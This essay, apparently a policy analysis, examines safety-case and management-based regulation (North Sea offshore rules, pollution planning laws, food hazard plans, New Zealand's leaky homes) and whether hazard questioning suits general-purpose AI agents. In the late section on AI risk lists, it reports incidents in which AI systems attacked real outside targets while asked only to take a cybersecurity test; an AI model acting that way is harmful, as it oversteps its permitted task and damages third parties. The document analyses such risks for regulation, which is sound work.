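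Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, found that people on the platform often ignored the permit system. Government inspectors had visited only weeks before the explosion and missed obvious faults. Cullen called their inspections "superficial to the point of being of little use". *Lessons from the North Sea* (Steinzor, 2011) reports that Cullen put this down partly to a persistent shortage of inspectors.

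The government accepted all 106 recommendations in Cullen's 1990 report. The first was to require the operator of each installation to submit a safety case. Cullen also wanted HSE to take over from the Department of Energy. He thought detailed rules encouraged companies to aim for compliance instead of studying the risks of their own workplaces, and dealt poorly with accidents in which several components interact.

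Piper Alpha is weaker evidence against fixed rules than it may seem. The operator already had a general duty as well as detailed rules to follow, and under either kind of law a competent inspector could have noticed that workers were ignoring permits. But the old law did not require the operator to work out in advance how neighbouring platforms could feed a fire, or to show anyone its findings.

### How a safety case works

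The 1992 regulations put Cullen's main recommendation into law. Since the end of November 1995, it has been illegal to operate an installation in British waters without an accepted safety case. An imaginary platform that compresses gas and sends it ashore illustrates the procedure.

The operator first identifies every hazard that could lead to a major accident. According to *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018), the legal definition of such an accident has always included deadly fires and explosions, major structural damage, some diving accidents, and any other work accident that kills or seriously injures at least five people. The 2015 version added serious environmental damage. A HAZOP team studying the compressor might find that gas could escape through a worn seal, explode and destroy the living quarters.

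The operator then estimates how often gas would escape, how often it would ignite and how many people would be nearby. Early safety cases relied heavily on these estimates. In 2006 HSE advised companies to reserve full numerical analysis for problems that are both complex and high-risk. HSE guidance that Steinzor cites puts the maximum tolerable risk of death for any individual at one in 1,000 a year, or about 3% over a 30-year career.

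Even below that ceiling, the operator must keep reducing the risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The test comes from a 1949 case brought by the widow of a miner killed when a bank of mining waste collapsed onto a road. The judge held that an employer may refuse a precaution only if the money, time and trouble it requires are grossly disproportionate to the risk it would avert.

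The guidance values each life saved at £1 million and uses a factor of six to allow for gross disproportion. Suppose the compressor would explode once in 2,000 years on average, and a blast wall would save 16 lives each time. If the platform has 25 years left to run, the expected number of lives saved is:

16 × 25 ÷ 2,000 = 0.2

At £1 million a life, the wall is worth £200,000. Multiplying that by six sets the limit on required spending at £1.2 million. ALARP therefore requires the wall if it costs £900,000, even though an ordinary cost-benefit test would reject it, but the operator can refuse if it costs £3 million.

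Small changes in the estimates can reverse the answer. If the platform will close in five years, the limit falls to £240,000, so workers on an old platform may get less protection from the same explosion. If the compressor is expected to explode once in 400 years, the limit for a 25-year platform rises to £6 million. The teams' estimates for one accident at the ammonia plant differed by a factor of 25,000. An operator that didn't want to build a wall might be able to avoid it without lying, by choosing the lower of two defensible estimates.

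Hopkins (2012), an Australian expert on industrial accidents, writes in *Explaining “Safety Case”* that HSE has since moved away from this arithmetic and relies more on good industry practice. If most similar platforms have blast walls, the operator will struggle to justify leaving one out. Hopkins welcomes the change. Economists put a much lower value on a life in poorer countries, so a company that used their figures could justify spending far less on the safety of a gas pipeline in Nigeria than in Japan. But a test based on common practice brings the regime closer to fixed rules, and it gives little guidance on a hazard that nobody in the industry has dealt with before.

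Next, the operator lists its safety-critical equipment, such as gas detectors, shutdown valves and the blast wall, and sets a performance standard for each item. A valve might have to close within 30 seconds. An independent specialist checks that the equipment is suitable and stays in good condition throughout the platform's life.

The operator submits all this to HSE, whose specialists may demand changes. HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) reports that, by March 1995, HSE had raised 13 objections that companies had to resolve before it would accept their cases, and another 575 that might have prevented acceptance. In a sample of the objections, about 45% concerned engineering and 40% the analysis of hazards and risks. Companies' responses included fitting new equipment and improving the fire protection on escape routes. This is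 some of the best evidence for the regime, because outside reviewers found faults that the companies' own analysts had left.

Once HSE has accepted the case, inspectors can visit the platform to check whether the operator is doing what it promised. An operator that does not follow the procedures in its safety case may be committing a crime. The case is therefore a set of detailed rules for one platform, written by its operator. An inspector can time the valve against the operator's 30-second figure as easily as if the government had set it.

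The operator must revise the case when the platform changes and must obtain HSE's acceptance for any material change. Under the 1992 regulations, operators also had to resubmit the whole case every three years. HSE concluded that repeated resubmissions were burdensome and achieved less each time, so in 2005 it replaced them with a thorough review every five years. The 2015 regulations, which implemented a European directive that drew heavily on the British regime, also require each company to have a corporate policy on preventing major accidents.

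### The fixed rules that remain

Cullen wanted to keep fixed rules, and *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* points out that he recommended both kinds of requirement. One of the government's first responses to Piper Alpha, in 1989, was a fixed rule requiring emergency shutdown valves on pipelines. These valves can stop oil from a neighbouring platform feeding a fire, so officials could require them without waiting for analysis.

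The newer regulations mostly set goals, but they still contain plenty of detail. A schedule to the 1996 design regulations covers room temperatures, doors, lavatories and arrangements for nursing mothers. Thompson and Taylor count 17 regulations in the original safety case law and 41 in the 2015 version. The number of schedules, which often prescribe what a safety case must contain, rose from 8 to 14.

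Wilkinson, who worked on the regime at HSE in the 1990s, was replying to a paper in which Leveson called the duty to produce a safety case itself prescriptive. He accepts this only in "a narrow, academic sense", because the company still chooses the arguments. Leveson also compared safety cases with the detailed rules for American nuclear submarines. Wilkinson objects that a single organisation runs a few similar classes of submarine, whereas oil installations range from drilling rigs to floating production ships, and even platforms that look alike have different equipment. His objection reflects the condition that regulated companies must be similar for a fixed rule to suit them all.

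The old and new regimes both combined rules with general duties, so comparing their results cannot separate the effect of rules from the effect of general duties. The government also changed the regulator at the same time.

### Leaks from 1995 to 2011

In *What Difference has the Cullen Report made?*, Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp grouped installations by type, location, water depth and age, and calculated how the number of oil and gas leaks per installation changed under the new regime. Between 1995 and 2011, it fell by 3.2% a year, which compounds to about 41% over the 16 years.

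Leaks could also have fallen because companies were producing less oil, or because high prices gave them more money for maintenance, so the result is less certain than it sounds. Acheampong and colleagues added these factors to two statistical models. The second model allows the number of leaks to vary more between groups, and fits the data better.

| What the model takes into account | Change per year, first model | Change per year, second model |
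|---|---|---|
| Characteristics of the installations | −3.2% (significant) | −3.6% (significant) |
| The same, plus oil price | −0.8% | −5.1% |
| The same, plus oil price and production | +2.1% | −2.9% |

None of the four figures that allow for oil price or production is statistically significant. Leaks may still have fallen, and three of the four figures point to a fall. Oil prices rose during much of the period, which makes it hard to separate the effect of price from the effect of time. But Acheampong and colleagues had said that if the regulations worked, the trend should be significantly downward after controlling for the amount of oil and gas produced, and it was not.

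According to the abstract, the study controls for production and oil prices, but the significant decline comes from the versions of the model that leave both out. The paper also misreports some of its figures. It describes a reduction of "0.97 releases per installation" over the whole period, but 0.97 is the ratio of one year's leak rate to the previous year's. It also reports a 21% reduction from 1995 to 2011, but the figure in the table is −0.209, a drop of about 0.2 leaks per year in each group of installations. The 21% is too small, because the second model's fall of 3.6% a year compounds to about 44% over the period.

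The timing of the fall in leaks makes it harder to credit the 1992 regulations. In a version of the first model that treats each year separately, the leak rate stayed within about 10% of its 1995 level until 2005. It was 26% lower in 2006 and 42% lower in 2008. The regulations may have cut leaks before 1995, or something later may explain the fall, such as HSE's inspections in the mid-2000s. The same version puts the 2011 leak rate at nearly five times the 1995 level, which looks like a fault in the data.

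Acheampong and colleagues report that major releases, the most serious leaks, fell further, from an average of 19 in 1997/98 to 3.6 in 2011/12. This is encouraging because large leaks are more likely to cause a disaster, but the figures are raw counts from a period when British oil production was mostly declining.

The study has no data from before the regime and no comparison country. A 41% fall in leaks under safety cases would be much weaker evidence for the regime if leaks had already been falling by 3% a year under the old rules, or if they fell as fast in countries that kept similar rules.

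### What HSE asked and what it measured

HSE's evaluation appeared in 1995, when some installations still had no accepted safety case. Researchers at the University of Aberdeen interviewed 78 people, mostly managers from 21 companies with duties under the regulations, and collected questionnaires from 1,102 workers. The managers overwhelmingly thought the regulations had improved the industry's approach to safety. Among the workers, 72% said the safety case requirement made them more confident, and only eight said it made them less confident.

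However, almost a quarter of the workers thought safety cases were HSE's instructions to companies, and more than a fifth thought HSE wrote them, so their confidence is weak evidence of the documents' quality. The workers were better placed to judge behaviour on their own installations. Over 80% said that managers and workers paid more attention to safety than before 1988, though the Piper Alpha disaster alone could have caused that change.

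HSE also examined 13 safety cases that estimated the risk before and after planned improvements. Expected deaths across the 13 installations fell 70%, from 4 a year to 1.19. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of the reduction. These figures are forecasts by companies that were trying to get their cases accepted, but they suggest that the analysis helped direct money to the most dangerous places.

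By the end of 1995 companies had spent an estimated £1.2–1.4 billion on complying with the regulations, roughly half of their total spending in response to Piper Alpha and Cullen's report. Nine of the 21 companies said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety. Most of the others gave more credit to Cullen's report. HSE accepts that the effects are hard to separate, partly because some companies acted in anticipation of the law.

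A later official review could draw on 20 more years of experience but relied even more on opinions. Burger (2019), in *Post Implementation Review (PIR) of The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive)*, describes a survey in which 20 of 21 company respondents, 12 of 14 workers' safety representatives and 13 of 14 HSE inspectors said that a safety case was the most effective way to control major hazards offshore. The review concluded that the regime was still "fit for purpose".

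The 45 favourable answers out of 49 do not show that the regime achieves its purpose of reducing the risk of major accidents. The respondents know the industry well, but many may never have worked under any other system. One company respondent strongly disagreed, and credited the whole safety management system, "not just one safety case that few people read". Burger found that companies spent about £43 million moving 320 installations to the 2015 rules, less than the government had forecast. Many respondents thought the changes had brought only minimal improvements.

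### Injuries in American and European waters

In the paper that Wilkinson criticises, Leveson wrote that offshore oil and some other industries with safety cases had "experienced much higher accident rates". Wilkinson replies that she gave no source and that North Sea data do not support her. The American evidence is mixed. Steinzor reproduces figures from the International Association of Drilling Contractors, which add up as follows for 2007 to 2009:

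| | US waters | European waters |
|---|---|---|
| Hours worked | 112.9 million | 106.0 million |
| Deaths | 5 | 1 |
| Injuries leading to days off | 108 | 171 |
| Injuries leading to restricted work | 237 | 109 |
| All recorded cases | 651 | 505 |

The United States did not have safety cases, and its death rate was nearly five times as high. But there were only six deaths in total, so the difference could plausibly be due to chance. If the two regions had been equally dangerous, there would still have been about a one in eight chance of at least five of the six deaths occurring in American waters.

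Europe had fewer recorded injury cases per hour worked than the United States, but more injuries that led to days off, possibly just because American companies were quicker to give injured workers lighter duties. Between 2007 and 2009, the rate of recorded cases fell by about a third in both regions, so the improvement probably did not depend on safety cases.

Companies reported these figures voluntarily, and nobody audited them. The figures cover only drilling contractors, and they are for European waters, which extend well beyond the British sector. OE Digital's *Safety case may be in store for US* quotes a broader claim by William Reilly, who co-chaired the American commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster. He said that the death rate in the Gulf of Mexico was five times that in the North Sea, even though the North Sea is "a more punishing environment". The comparison favours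 the North Sea regimes, but the countries differ in much more than their safety law.

Everyday injury rates are also a poor guide to the risk of an explosion, because a company can have few slips and falls and still neglect its gas detectors. Wilkinson, Hopkins and Steinzor disagree about safety cases, but all three warn against judging major hazards this way.

### Neglected equipment and hidden documents

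In the mid-2000s HSE inspected about 100 offshore installations because it was worried about their condition. According to Steinzor, it rated the physical state of more than half as "poor". HSE also tested the ventilation systems meant to keep smoke and gas out of the refuge where workers shelter, and 64% of those tests showed some failure. Some operators had copied the same performance standards to all their installations, even though the equipment differed.

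Paterson notes that HSE found the main structures and the main equipment for containing oil and gas reasonably well controlled. But other pipes and valves were deteriorating, and companies struggled to track which equipment was defective or overdue for maintenance. HSE blamed low oil prices in the 1990s and the job cuts that followed.

Steinzor, an American law professor, treats the inspections as evidence that safety cases do not work as claimed. An operator may describe an excellent ventilation system in its case and then fail to maintain it. A fixed rule requiring a yearly test of every refuge would have been simple to write and enforce. However, HSE did discover the neglect, and leaks fell soon afterwards. HSE had to test equipment on the platforms to find the neglect, because reading documents in an office would not have revealed it.

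Steinzor's other main objection is secrecy. Companies and HSE keep safety cases confidential, whereas American pollution permits are public. Even workers' representatives see a full safety case only in limited circumstances. Insurers, journalists and academics cannot check whether a British operator has copied its analysis from another platform, or whether HSE accepted a weak argument. This may be one reason evaluations of the regime depend so heavily on the opinions of the people inside it.

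Steinzor also thinks the regime tolerates too much risk. Its upper limit of one in 1,000 a year adds up to about 44 in 1,000 over a 45-year career. She cites an American table of workplace chemical limits in which the highest risk over the same period is ten in 1,000. The British limit is high, though ALARP should push most workers' risk well below it.

Her criticism of the value placed on a life is less convincing. She compares the British figure of £1 million, then about $1.58 million, with the US Environmental Protection Agency's $8.8 million. But she also reports the factor of six, which raises the British limit to about $9.5 million per life saved.

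She also asks why BP, which had long experience of safety cases in the North Sea, failed so badly in the Gulf of Mexico. If writing safety cases had changed how the company thought about risk, one would expect the change to carry over to its work there. In the 1995 survey, 15 of 16 operating companies did say the British regulations had benefited their work overseas. But American law did not require a safety case in the Gulf, so the disaster could equally suggest that companies take more care where a regulator makes them.

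### Hopkins on the regulator

Hopkins argues that a safety case regime needs five things. Companies must analyse their hazards, involve their workers and make their case to a regulator. The regulator must be competent, independent and well funded. The law must also impose a general duty to reduce risk, so that a company cannot excuse itself by pointing to a gap in the rules.

Hopkins illustrates what the general duty adds with a dispute that followed the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery. American officials proposed $87 million in new fines, partly because old relief valves did not meet an industry standard. BP replied that the standard was only a recommended practice. Under a British-style duty, the court would have asked whether BP had done everything reasonably practicable, and BP's argument about the standard's legal status would not have helped it much.

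The main expense of a safety case regime is the regulator. Its staff need to discuss risk with a company's own specialists as equals, which Hopkins says means paying them much more than regulators usually earn. They also have to visit installations and check that the promised controls work. After Deepwater Horizon, the American offshore agency had about 55 inspectors for 3,500 facilities, and its director said it would carry out very few audits of companies' new safety systems. Steinzor concludes from such facts that the United States should not adopt safety cases, while Hopkins thinks it should adopt them only after building a regulator to run them.

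Hopkins's clearest example of a safety case without such a regulator is the one for a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that crashed in Afghanistan in 2006. The safety case failed to identify the hazards that led to the crash. Officials approved it internally, at a "customer acceptance conference", and no outside regulator examined it. Charles Haddon-Cave's official Nimrod Review of 2009 called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and accused those responsible of incompetence, complacency and cynicism.

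An independent reader might have caught the errors, as HSE's specialists did with many early offshore cases. Wilkinson complains that Leveson relied too heavily on Nimrod, which he considers a seriously flawed safety case. But he accepts that Leveson is right to worry that a person whose job is to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. The Nimrod case illustrates this bias, which outside review can reduce but not remove, because a reviewer who reads only the finished argument may never learn which awkward questions the author left out.

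Hopkins quotes two other defenders of safety cases, Fitzgerald and Breen, who conclude that the legitimate criticisms concern how people implement safety cases, not the fundamentals. They have a point, since failures where a regime wasn't properly implemented are weak evidence against its design. But this argument could be used to excuse any failure. A regime that works only with plenty of highly paid inspectors should be judged partly by how often governments pay for them.

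Hopkins relies on expert opinion to judge whether the regime prevents disasters, because direct evidence is lacking. He cites a 2006 study for HSE that found no direct evidence that similar rules for onshore plants had reduced the risk of major accidents, but also concluded that none should be expected because such accidents are so rare. Wilkinson quotes a 2003 literature review for HSE by Vectra, a consultancy, which found good support for the view that safety cases improve the identification and control of hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations in such a structured way before preparing one. The review's findings on safety culture were less certain, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost.

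### Eight hundred pages

Managers were already complaining about paperwork in 1995, and the documents seem to have grown since. Steinzor quotes an estimate from around 2010 by a consultant at the firm ERM that the safety case for a medium-sized platform is between 390 and 610 pages long. By 2018 Thompson and Taylor, who work for the same firm, were writing about cases of 800 to 1,000 pages.

Thompson and Taylor blame the requirement that a safety case be self-contained for producing documents that almost nobody on the platform will read. An electrical specialist at the regulator wants details of how the generators are protected, and a process specialist may want the size of the opening in each relief valve. Each request is reasonable, but together they make the document long. The description of the safety management system alone can exceed 100 pages. Thompson and Taylor say the industry increasingly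 sees the safety case as a box-ticking exercise, which is what Cullen had disliked about the old rules.

Consultants earn money from writing these documents, so their complaint carries some weight. They propose keeping technical details in searchable databases and giving workers a short "light" version of the case. A short version would help a technician who needs to know why a particular valve matters. But moving the details out of the safety case could make it harder to establish exactly what the regulator accepted, especially if the company later updated the database. And a summary that leaves out the doubtful assumptions could give workers more confidence than the full analysis justifies.

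## Results of required risk planning in other industries

The studies of North Sea leaks had no comparison group, because every installation in British waters needed a safety case. A better test is possible with American factories, because 14 states began in the 1990s to require manufacturers to plan how they would reduce toxic chemicals, while other states did not.

### Pollution plans in 14 states

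The laws required each factory to review its production processes and develop its own goals and procedures for reducing risk. They did not set emissions limits or prescribe equipment. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) used records from just over 31,000 factories to compare changes under these laws with changes elsewhere.

Coglianese and Nash report in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* that factories under the planning laws cut toxic chemicals by nearly 60,000 pounds (27 tonnes) more than comparable factories. Comparing factories this way excludes cuts that would probably have happened anyway. For example, if a factory covered by the law cut its toxic releases from 500,000 pounds to 380,000 while a similar factory in another state went from 500,000 to 440,000, the law would account for 60,000 pounds of the cut,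 not 120,000. Bennear also found that factories under the laws were more likely to practise source reduction, which means creating less waste.

A plan doesn't oblige anyone to pollute less, so this result needs explaining. Coglianese and Nash suggest that companies overlook some money-saving changes because looking for them is expensive. A manager might never investigate whether a cheaper, less toxic solvent would clean her parts. Once the law makes her investigate, she has good reason to switch if it works.

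If that is the mechanism, the gains should shrink as companies run out of easy changes. The Transportation Research Board's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018) cites Bennear's study among research suggesting that the effect is hard to sustain, because at least some companies come to treat planning as a paperwork exercise, which workers in the offshore industry call "pencil-whipping".

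Bennear's comparison has other limits. She measured chemicals by weight, so a factory that replaced ten tonnes of a mild solvent with one tonne of a deadly one would count as a success. Factories also report their own releases, and only for chemicals they use above a threshold. The Transportation Research Board describes how some smaller companies stayed below the threshold of a separate planning rule for hazardous chemicals by storing chemicals off-site, sometimes in unsafe conditions.

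But the comparison may understate the benefit. Bui and Kapon (2011), in *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, followed nearly 6,500 factories for 16 years and estimated that related state programmes, which mostly offered advice and grants or charged reporting fees, cut releases by 11–15%. Useful information also spread to factories in other states, mainly within the same industry. If ideas from the compulsory plans spread in the same way, some of Bennear's comparison factories benefited from laws that did not apply to them.

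Records without a comparison group can be misleading. In 1998 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started a voluntary programme to improve management at metal-finishing companies. About 300 companies joined and could show they had reduced their environmental impact since 1992, but Coglianese and Nash report that many of the improvements came before the programme began.

Coglianese and Nash conclude that management-based strategies deserve more use but are unlikely to produce results large or reliable enough to be the mainstay of environmental protection. Coglianese and Crum nevertheless cite Bennear's results in support of making such strategies the main way to regulate AI, while warning that success is never guaranteed. Environmental regulators can usually set a limit on emissions instead, so the two positions are compatible if AI regulators lack a similarly good alternative.

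### Hazard plans for juice and meat

Coglianese and Crum's other evidence comes from food safety. American regulators require some food companies to use hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP). A company works out where contamination could occur, chooses the steps at which to prevent it, and monitors those steps. A juice maker might identify bacteria on apple skins, choose heating as the control, and record the temperature of every batch.

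Minor and Parrett (2017), in *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration’s Final Juice HACCP*, examined the rule for juice using records of illnesses and outbreaks from 1998 to 2008. They compared the change after the rule took effect with the change in a group it did not cover. They estimated that the rule prevented between 462 and 508 illnesses a year, and found that its benefits compared favourably with its cost. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had expected the rule to cost $23 million a year after the first year, or roughly $45,000 to $50,000 per illness prevented. The true cost per illness is lower if many cases went unreported.

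The FDA's cost estimate appears in the Mercatus Center's *Federal Regulation of Food Safety*, whose author attended a meeting about the juice rule and thinks the planning was unnecessary because only apple and orange juice were causing problems: "The solution was not HACCP, it was pasteurization." If so, a fixed rule requiring companies to pasteurise those two juices might have prevented most of the same illnesses with less paperwork. Minor and Parrett's estimate doesn't show whether it would have, because it covers everything companies did in response to the rule.

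The effect of planning is even harder to isolate for meat and poultry, where the main HACCP rule dates from 1996. Ollinger and Mueller (2003), in *Managing for Safer Food*, estimated that the rule raised wholesale prices by about 1%. According to the USDA Economic Research Service, which published their study, during the same period the government also issued rules on safe handling, made it illegal to sell ground beef containing a dangerous strain of *E. coli*, and began testing for that strain. Any fall in illness could be due to these measures as well as the plans.

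The 1996 rule required more than planning. The Consumer Federation of America (2015) explains that the government set performance standards for reducing harmful bacteria and took samples to check them, but that a court case involving the processor Supreme Beef weakened the government's power to enforce its rules. A company with a complete hazard plan could therefore produce contaminated meat and face less pressure to improve.

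Minor and Parrett (2020), in *An evaluation of the USDA's policy to reduce listeria illnesses*, studied narrower rules on listeria, a bacterium that can kill, in ready-to-eat meat and poultry. They estimated that the rules prevented about 60 recorded illnesses a year. To allow for cases that doctors missed or did not report, they multiplied this by 2.3, and they valued each illness at $1.5 million:

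60 × 2.3 × $1.5 million ≈ $207 million

The published benefit is $208 million a year, presumably calculated from unrounded numbers, against a cost of about $22 million. On these assumptions, the rules would pay for themselves even if they prevented only seven of the 60 illnesses. This is a strong case for the listeria rules but a weaker one for hazard planning, because the estimate combines the effects of all the requirements in both the proposed and final rules.

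### What was missing in New Zealand

New Zealand's leaky homes are the best-documented failure of regulating by goals instead of detailed rules. The new building code, which came into force on 1 January 1993, set goals for the finished building but, unlike the American pollution laws, did not require each builder to keep a plan for managing risk. According to Layton's *Regulating the Building Industry*, the government wanted to help the economy by encouraging innovation and efficiency in building.

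The estimate of 42,000 affected homes is at the low end. The trade magazine Building puts the number at 89,000 homes built between 1992 and 2002, a quarter of all new homes. In *Regulatory Lessons from the Leaky Home Experience*, the economist Brian Easton reports cost estimates from NZ$11.3 billion to NZ$33 billion, or 6% to 18% of New Zealand's annual output. The highest is based on 110,000 homes at NZ$300,000 each.

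The NZ Herald blames untreated timber frames, unsuitable designs and new types of cladding that other countries had approved but performed badly in New Zealand's weather. These problems made each other worse. A wall with rot-resistant timber may survive a small leak for years, and untreated timber may last if the wall stays dry. Anyone who asked "What if water gets behind the cladding?" would have had a good chance of noticing the danger, but the code left it to builders and designers to think of asking.

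Some builders did not know how to meet the code's requirement to keep water out. The government published model designs they could copy, but a contributor to Building Today says the original designs barely covered three types of cladding and gave no effective guidance on exterior windows. Officials assumed that architects would use their own skills for anything more complicated. The same writer defends the code by saying that "Not one leaky building complied" with it. That may be true, but the requirement does little good if a quarter of new homes can fail it before anyone intervenes.

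*Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation* attributes part of the failure to the limited ability of insurance and the courts to identify and price the main causes of leaks. The threat of lawsuits should have made builders careful, and insurers should have charged more to cover risky designs. The paper distinguishes risks that people could assess from uncertainty about what the new regime would produce. For example, an insurer can use past claims to price cover for a familiar roof but has none to use for a new cladding. Rot can also take years to appear, by which time the company that built the house may have closed.

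Inspection was probably the most important missing safeguard. A competent inspector who rejected unproven walls could have stopped a careless builder before courts or insurers had anything to act on. But certifiers and local authorities were often too lenient to do this, which fits Peter May's view that a more prescriptive regime would probably have caught the problem sooner.

Stricter inspectors would still have needed to know which walls leaked, and *Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation* also criticises the weak feedback from the local authorities that applied the code. An authority that approved 20 homes with a new cladding might see one leak and blame the builder, when the same cladding was failing nationwide. Mumford, writing in the journal *Policy Quarterly*, suggests treating new regulatory regimes as experiments, and asks whether this would have given early warning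 of the code's weaknesses.

In 2004 New Zealand adopted a new regime that *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation* describes as more conservative but still performance-based. The government evidently thought goals could work with better support.

### Rare disasters

The National Academies committee, whose members included Coglianese and an HSE official, considered when to require companies to manage risk in industries where a catastrophe is possible. It favoured such a requirement where the causes of an accident are complex and differ from site to site, because the regulator can't know them all. Specific rules may be enough for familiar dangers that most companies share.

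The committee expects disappointing results if the regulator can't enforce the duty or the companies can't do the analysis, unless the government can fix the problem. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster killed 11 workers in 2010, the United States required offshore operators to adopt safety management systems. The regulator had trouble hiring technical staff, so it required operators to have outside auditors check their systems within two years and every three years after that.

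It is difficult to tell whether this made another blowout less likely. Weeks before the disaster, President Obama had said that new technology made offshore drilling significantly safer, and the accident record gave him little reason to doubt it. The committee warns that a regime can look better than it is after a long quiet period, or worse than it is after one catastrophe.

Suppose an industry has a disaster once every 20 years on average, and a new law halves that rate. The chance of getting through the next 20 years without a disaster rises only from 37% to 61%. Someone who initially gave the law a 50% chance of working should be only about 62% confident that it had worked after 20 years without a disaster. A disaster during those years would also be weak evidence that the law had failed, since there would be a 39% chance of at least one even if the law had halved the rate.

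International companies make the comparison even harder. A British drilling company working in American waters may already have had a safety management system because British law required one, so the American rule might change little. The committee concludes that the benefit of such rules "may not be provable empirically", and that claims about different kinds of regulation are too often anecdotal.

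Without better evidence, regulators have taken opposite approaches. The American pipeline regulator has added detail to its planning requirements because some operators found them ambiguous or managed risk poorly. British and Norwegian offshore regulators have kept such detail to a minimum, fearing that companies would otherwise take less responsibility for safety.

The committee suggests collecting data on near misses, which happen more often than disasters. But regulators may end up measuring what is easy to count instead of what causes catastrophes.

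### Checking the results

In the pollution and food cases, companies analysed their own risks, but outsiders could see some of the results. Factories had to report their releases to a public database, and health officials recorded outbreaks of illness. In New Zealand, the damage was hidden inside walls, and local authorities had no good way to combine what they learned. Juice makers could pasteurise and New Zealand builders could have used treated timber, so the availability of a remedy doesn't explain the difference.

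The known successes come from places where somebody records the harm, but researchers can measure success only in such places. Planning might work equally well elsewhere without anyone being able to show it. Bui and Kapon's results are partial evidence against this possibility because they compare different chemicals under the same kinds of programme. Reporting fees and non-reporting penalties affected factories' releases only for chemicals that regulators could easily monitor.

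Enforcement also appears to have mattered in Boston, where the EPA set a goal for cleaning up the Charles River. Coglianese and Nash describe research that attributes much of the improvement in water quality to the inspections and enforcement that followed. New Zealand's authorities could have made similar checks by opening up a sample of walls every year, probably for a tiny fraction of what the repairs cost.

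## Whether the argument for hazard questioning holds for general-purpose AI

A juice maker knows that people will drink the juice. The developer of a general-purpose model knows far less about what its customers will do with it, so the results from food plants and oil platforms may not carry over. Whether they do depends on an argument with six premises:

1. A fixed rule covers only the hazards its authors foresaw.
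2. For general-purpose AI, the list of foreseen hazards is badly incomplete.
3. Structured questioning finds hazards that are not on the list.
4. People can describe an AI deployment well enough to question it.
5. Developers will answer the questions honestly and act on the answers.
6. Someone competent can check their work.

Premises 1 to 4 are about what questioning can discover. The argument for a law that makes companies ask the questions also needs premises 5 and 6, because a company can find a hazard and do nothing about it, as BP did at Texas City.

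Premise 1 is true of rules that specify an action or a design, but not of rules that specify a result. A lender can obey a ban on racial data and still discriminate through postcodes, because whoever wrote the ban didn't think to ban those too. But a cap on the gap between groups' approval rates works whatever variable the lender uses.

Premise 3 has fair support from engineering. Google's engineers found the flaw in the road-closure system before launch, and an STPA team found the causes of a fire that an experienced HAZOP team had missed. But those studies don't compare questioning with a fixed rule, and questioning doesn't find every hazard. The two analysts who studied the collision-avoidance system probably missed at least six between them.

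### 1,725 entries and a short list of losses

Coglianese and Crum cite the MIT repository's list of more than 1,000 risks as evidence of how varied the dangers of AI are. The list opened in August 2024 with about 770 entries, according to MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), and passed 1,000 that December. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues count 1,725 entries from 74 published frameworks in the March 2026 update of their paper *The AI Risk Repository* (2024).

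The total more than doubled in 16 months, but this is weak evidence that nobody can list the dangers of AI, because the total counts entries rather than distinct risks. The researchers took the categories and subcategories from each framework, so a danger that 30 frameworks mention can appear 30 times. The total also depends heavily on which documents they add. Nine frameworks added about 600 entries in April 2025, and another nine added about 200 that December.

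Slattery and colleagues could sort 1,506 of the entries into seven broad domains, such as misinformation and malicious use, with 24 subdomains. The other entries lacked detail or did not describe a risk. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* lists all 24 subdomains, and several are not losses in the engineering sense. "Governance failure", for example, makes losses more likely but harms nobody by itself. Without such items, the list of losses would fit on a page. People might die, lose money, face discrimination, have their private information exposed, or lose control over decisions that matter to them.

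The routes to those losses are much harder to list. In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes recent incidents in which AI systems attacked real outside targets when people had asked them only to complete a cybersecurity test. Cyberattacks are on MIT's list, so the outcome was familiar. But someone writing rules against AI cyberattacks would probably have had criminals in mind, and might not have thought of a model that attacks an outsider while taking a test.

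Premise 2 is therefore true of the routes to a loss but mostly false of the losses themselves. This suits STPA, which starts from a short list of losses and looks for the routes. It also suits a simpler law that names the losses, makes the company pay for them whatever the route, and lets the company work out how to prevent them. Such a law works poorly if a company could cause more harm than it could pay for, or if nobody can trace the harm back to the company.

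A short list can also leave people out, because its contents depend on whom the analyst counts. Slattery and colleagues found that only 3% of the 74 frameworks mention the welfare of AI systems and only 7% mention risks from several AI agents interacting. Some frameworks may omit AI welfare deliberately, since people disagree about whether an AI system can suffer. Omitting interactions between agents is harder to defend, because agents already work together in fields such as finance and engineering.

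Standards bodies tell companies to consider a wide range of people affected by their systems. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) cite a standard that lists taxi unions, parking enforcers and disability advocates among the people self-driving cars affect. But they report that methods for involving such people remain limited or little used.

Suppose the developer of the payment agent counts only its customers' losses. It tightens the fraud filter and wrongful payments fall, but the agent starts to reject genuine invoices from small suppliers whose paperwork looks unusual. These suppliers, who are not the developer's customers, go unpaid for weeks and may never find out why.

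Some losses are too spread out for any single analysis to find. MIT's list includes worse jobs and greater inequality, but an analyst studying one payment agent would be unlikely to conclude that thousands of bookkeepers might lose their jobs.

### Describing an agent whose users add tools

Suppose the payment agent comes with three tools, which let it read invoices, look up suppliers and pay them. An analyst could probably describe that system in an afternoon. Then a customer connects it to her email, her calendar and a shared folder. Each method of questioning needs some information that is now harder to get:

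| Method | What it needs | With the three original tools | After the customer adds three more |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMEA | Parts whose failures someone can name | The lookup tool can return the wrong supplier. | The developer may never have seen the new tools and can't list how they fail. |
| HAZOP | A statement of what should happen | The agent pays each approved invoice once. | The agent does whatever the customer asks. |
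| STPA | A diagram of commands and feedback | The agent orders a payment, and the bank confirms it. | Each tool adds commands, and text from one tool can affect the commands the agent gives to another. |

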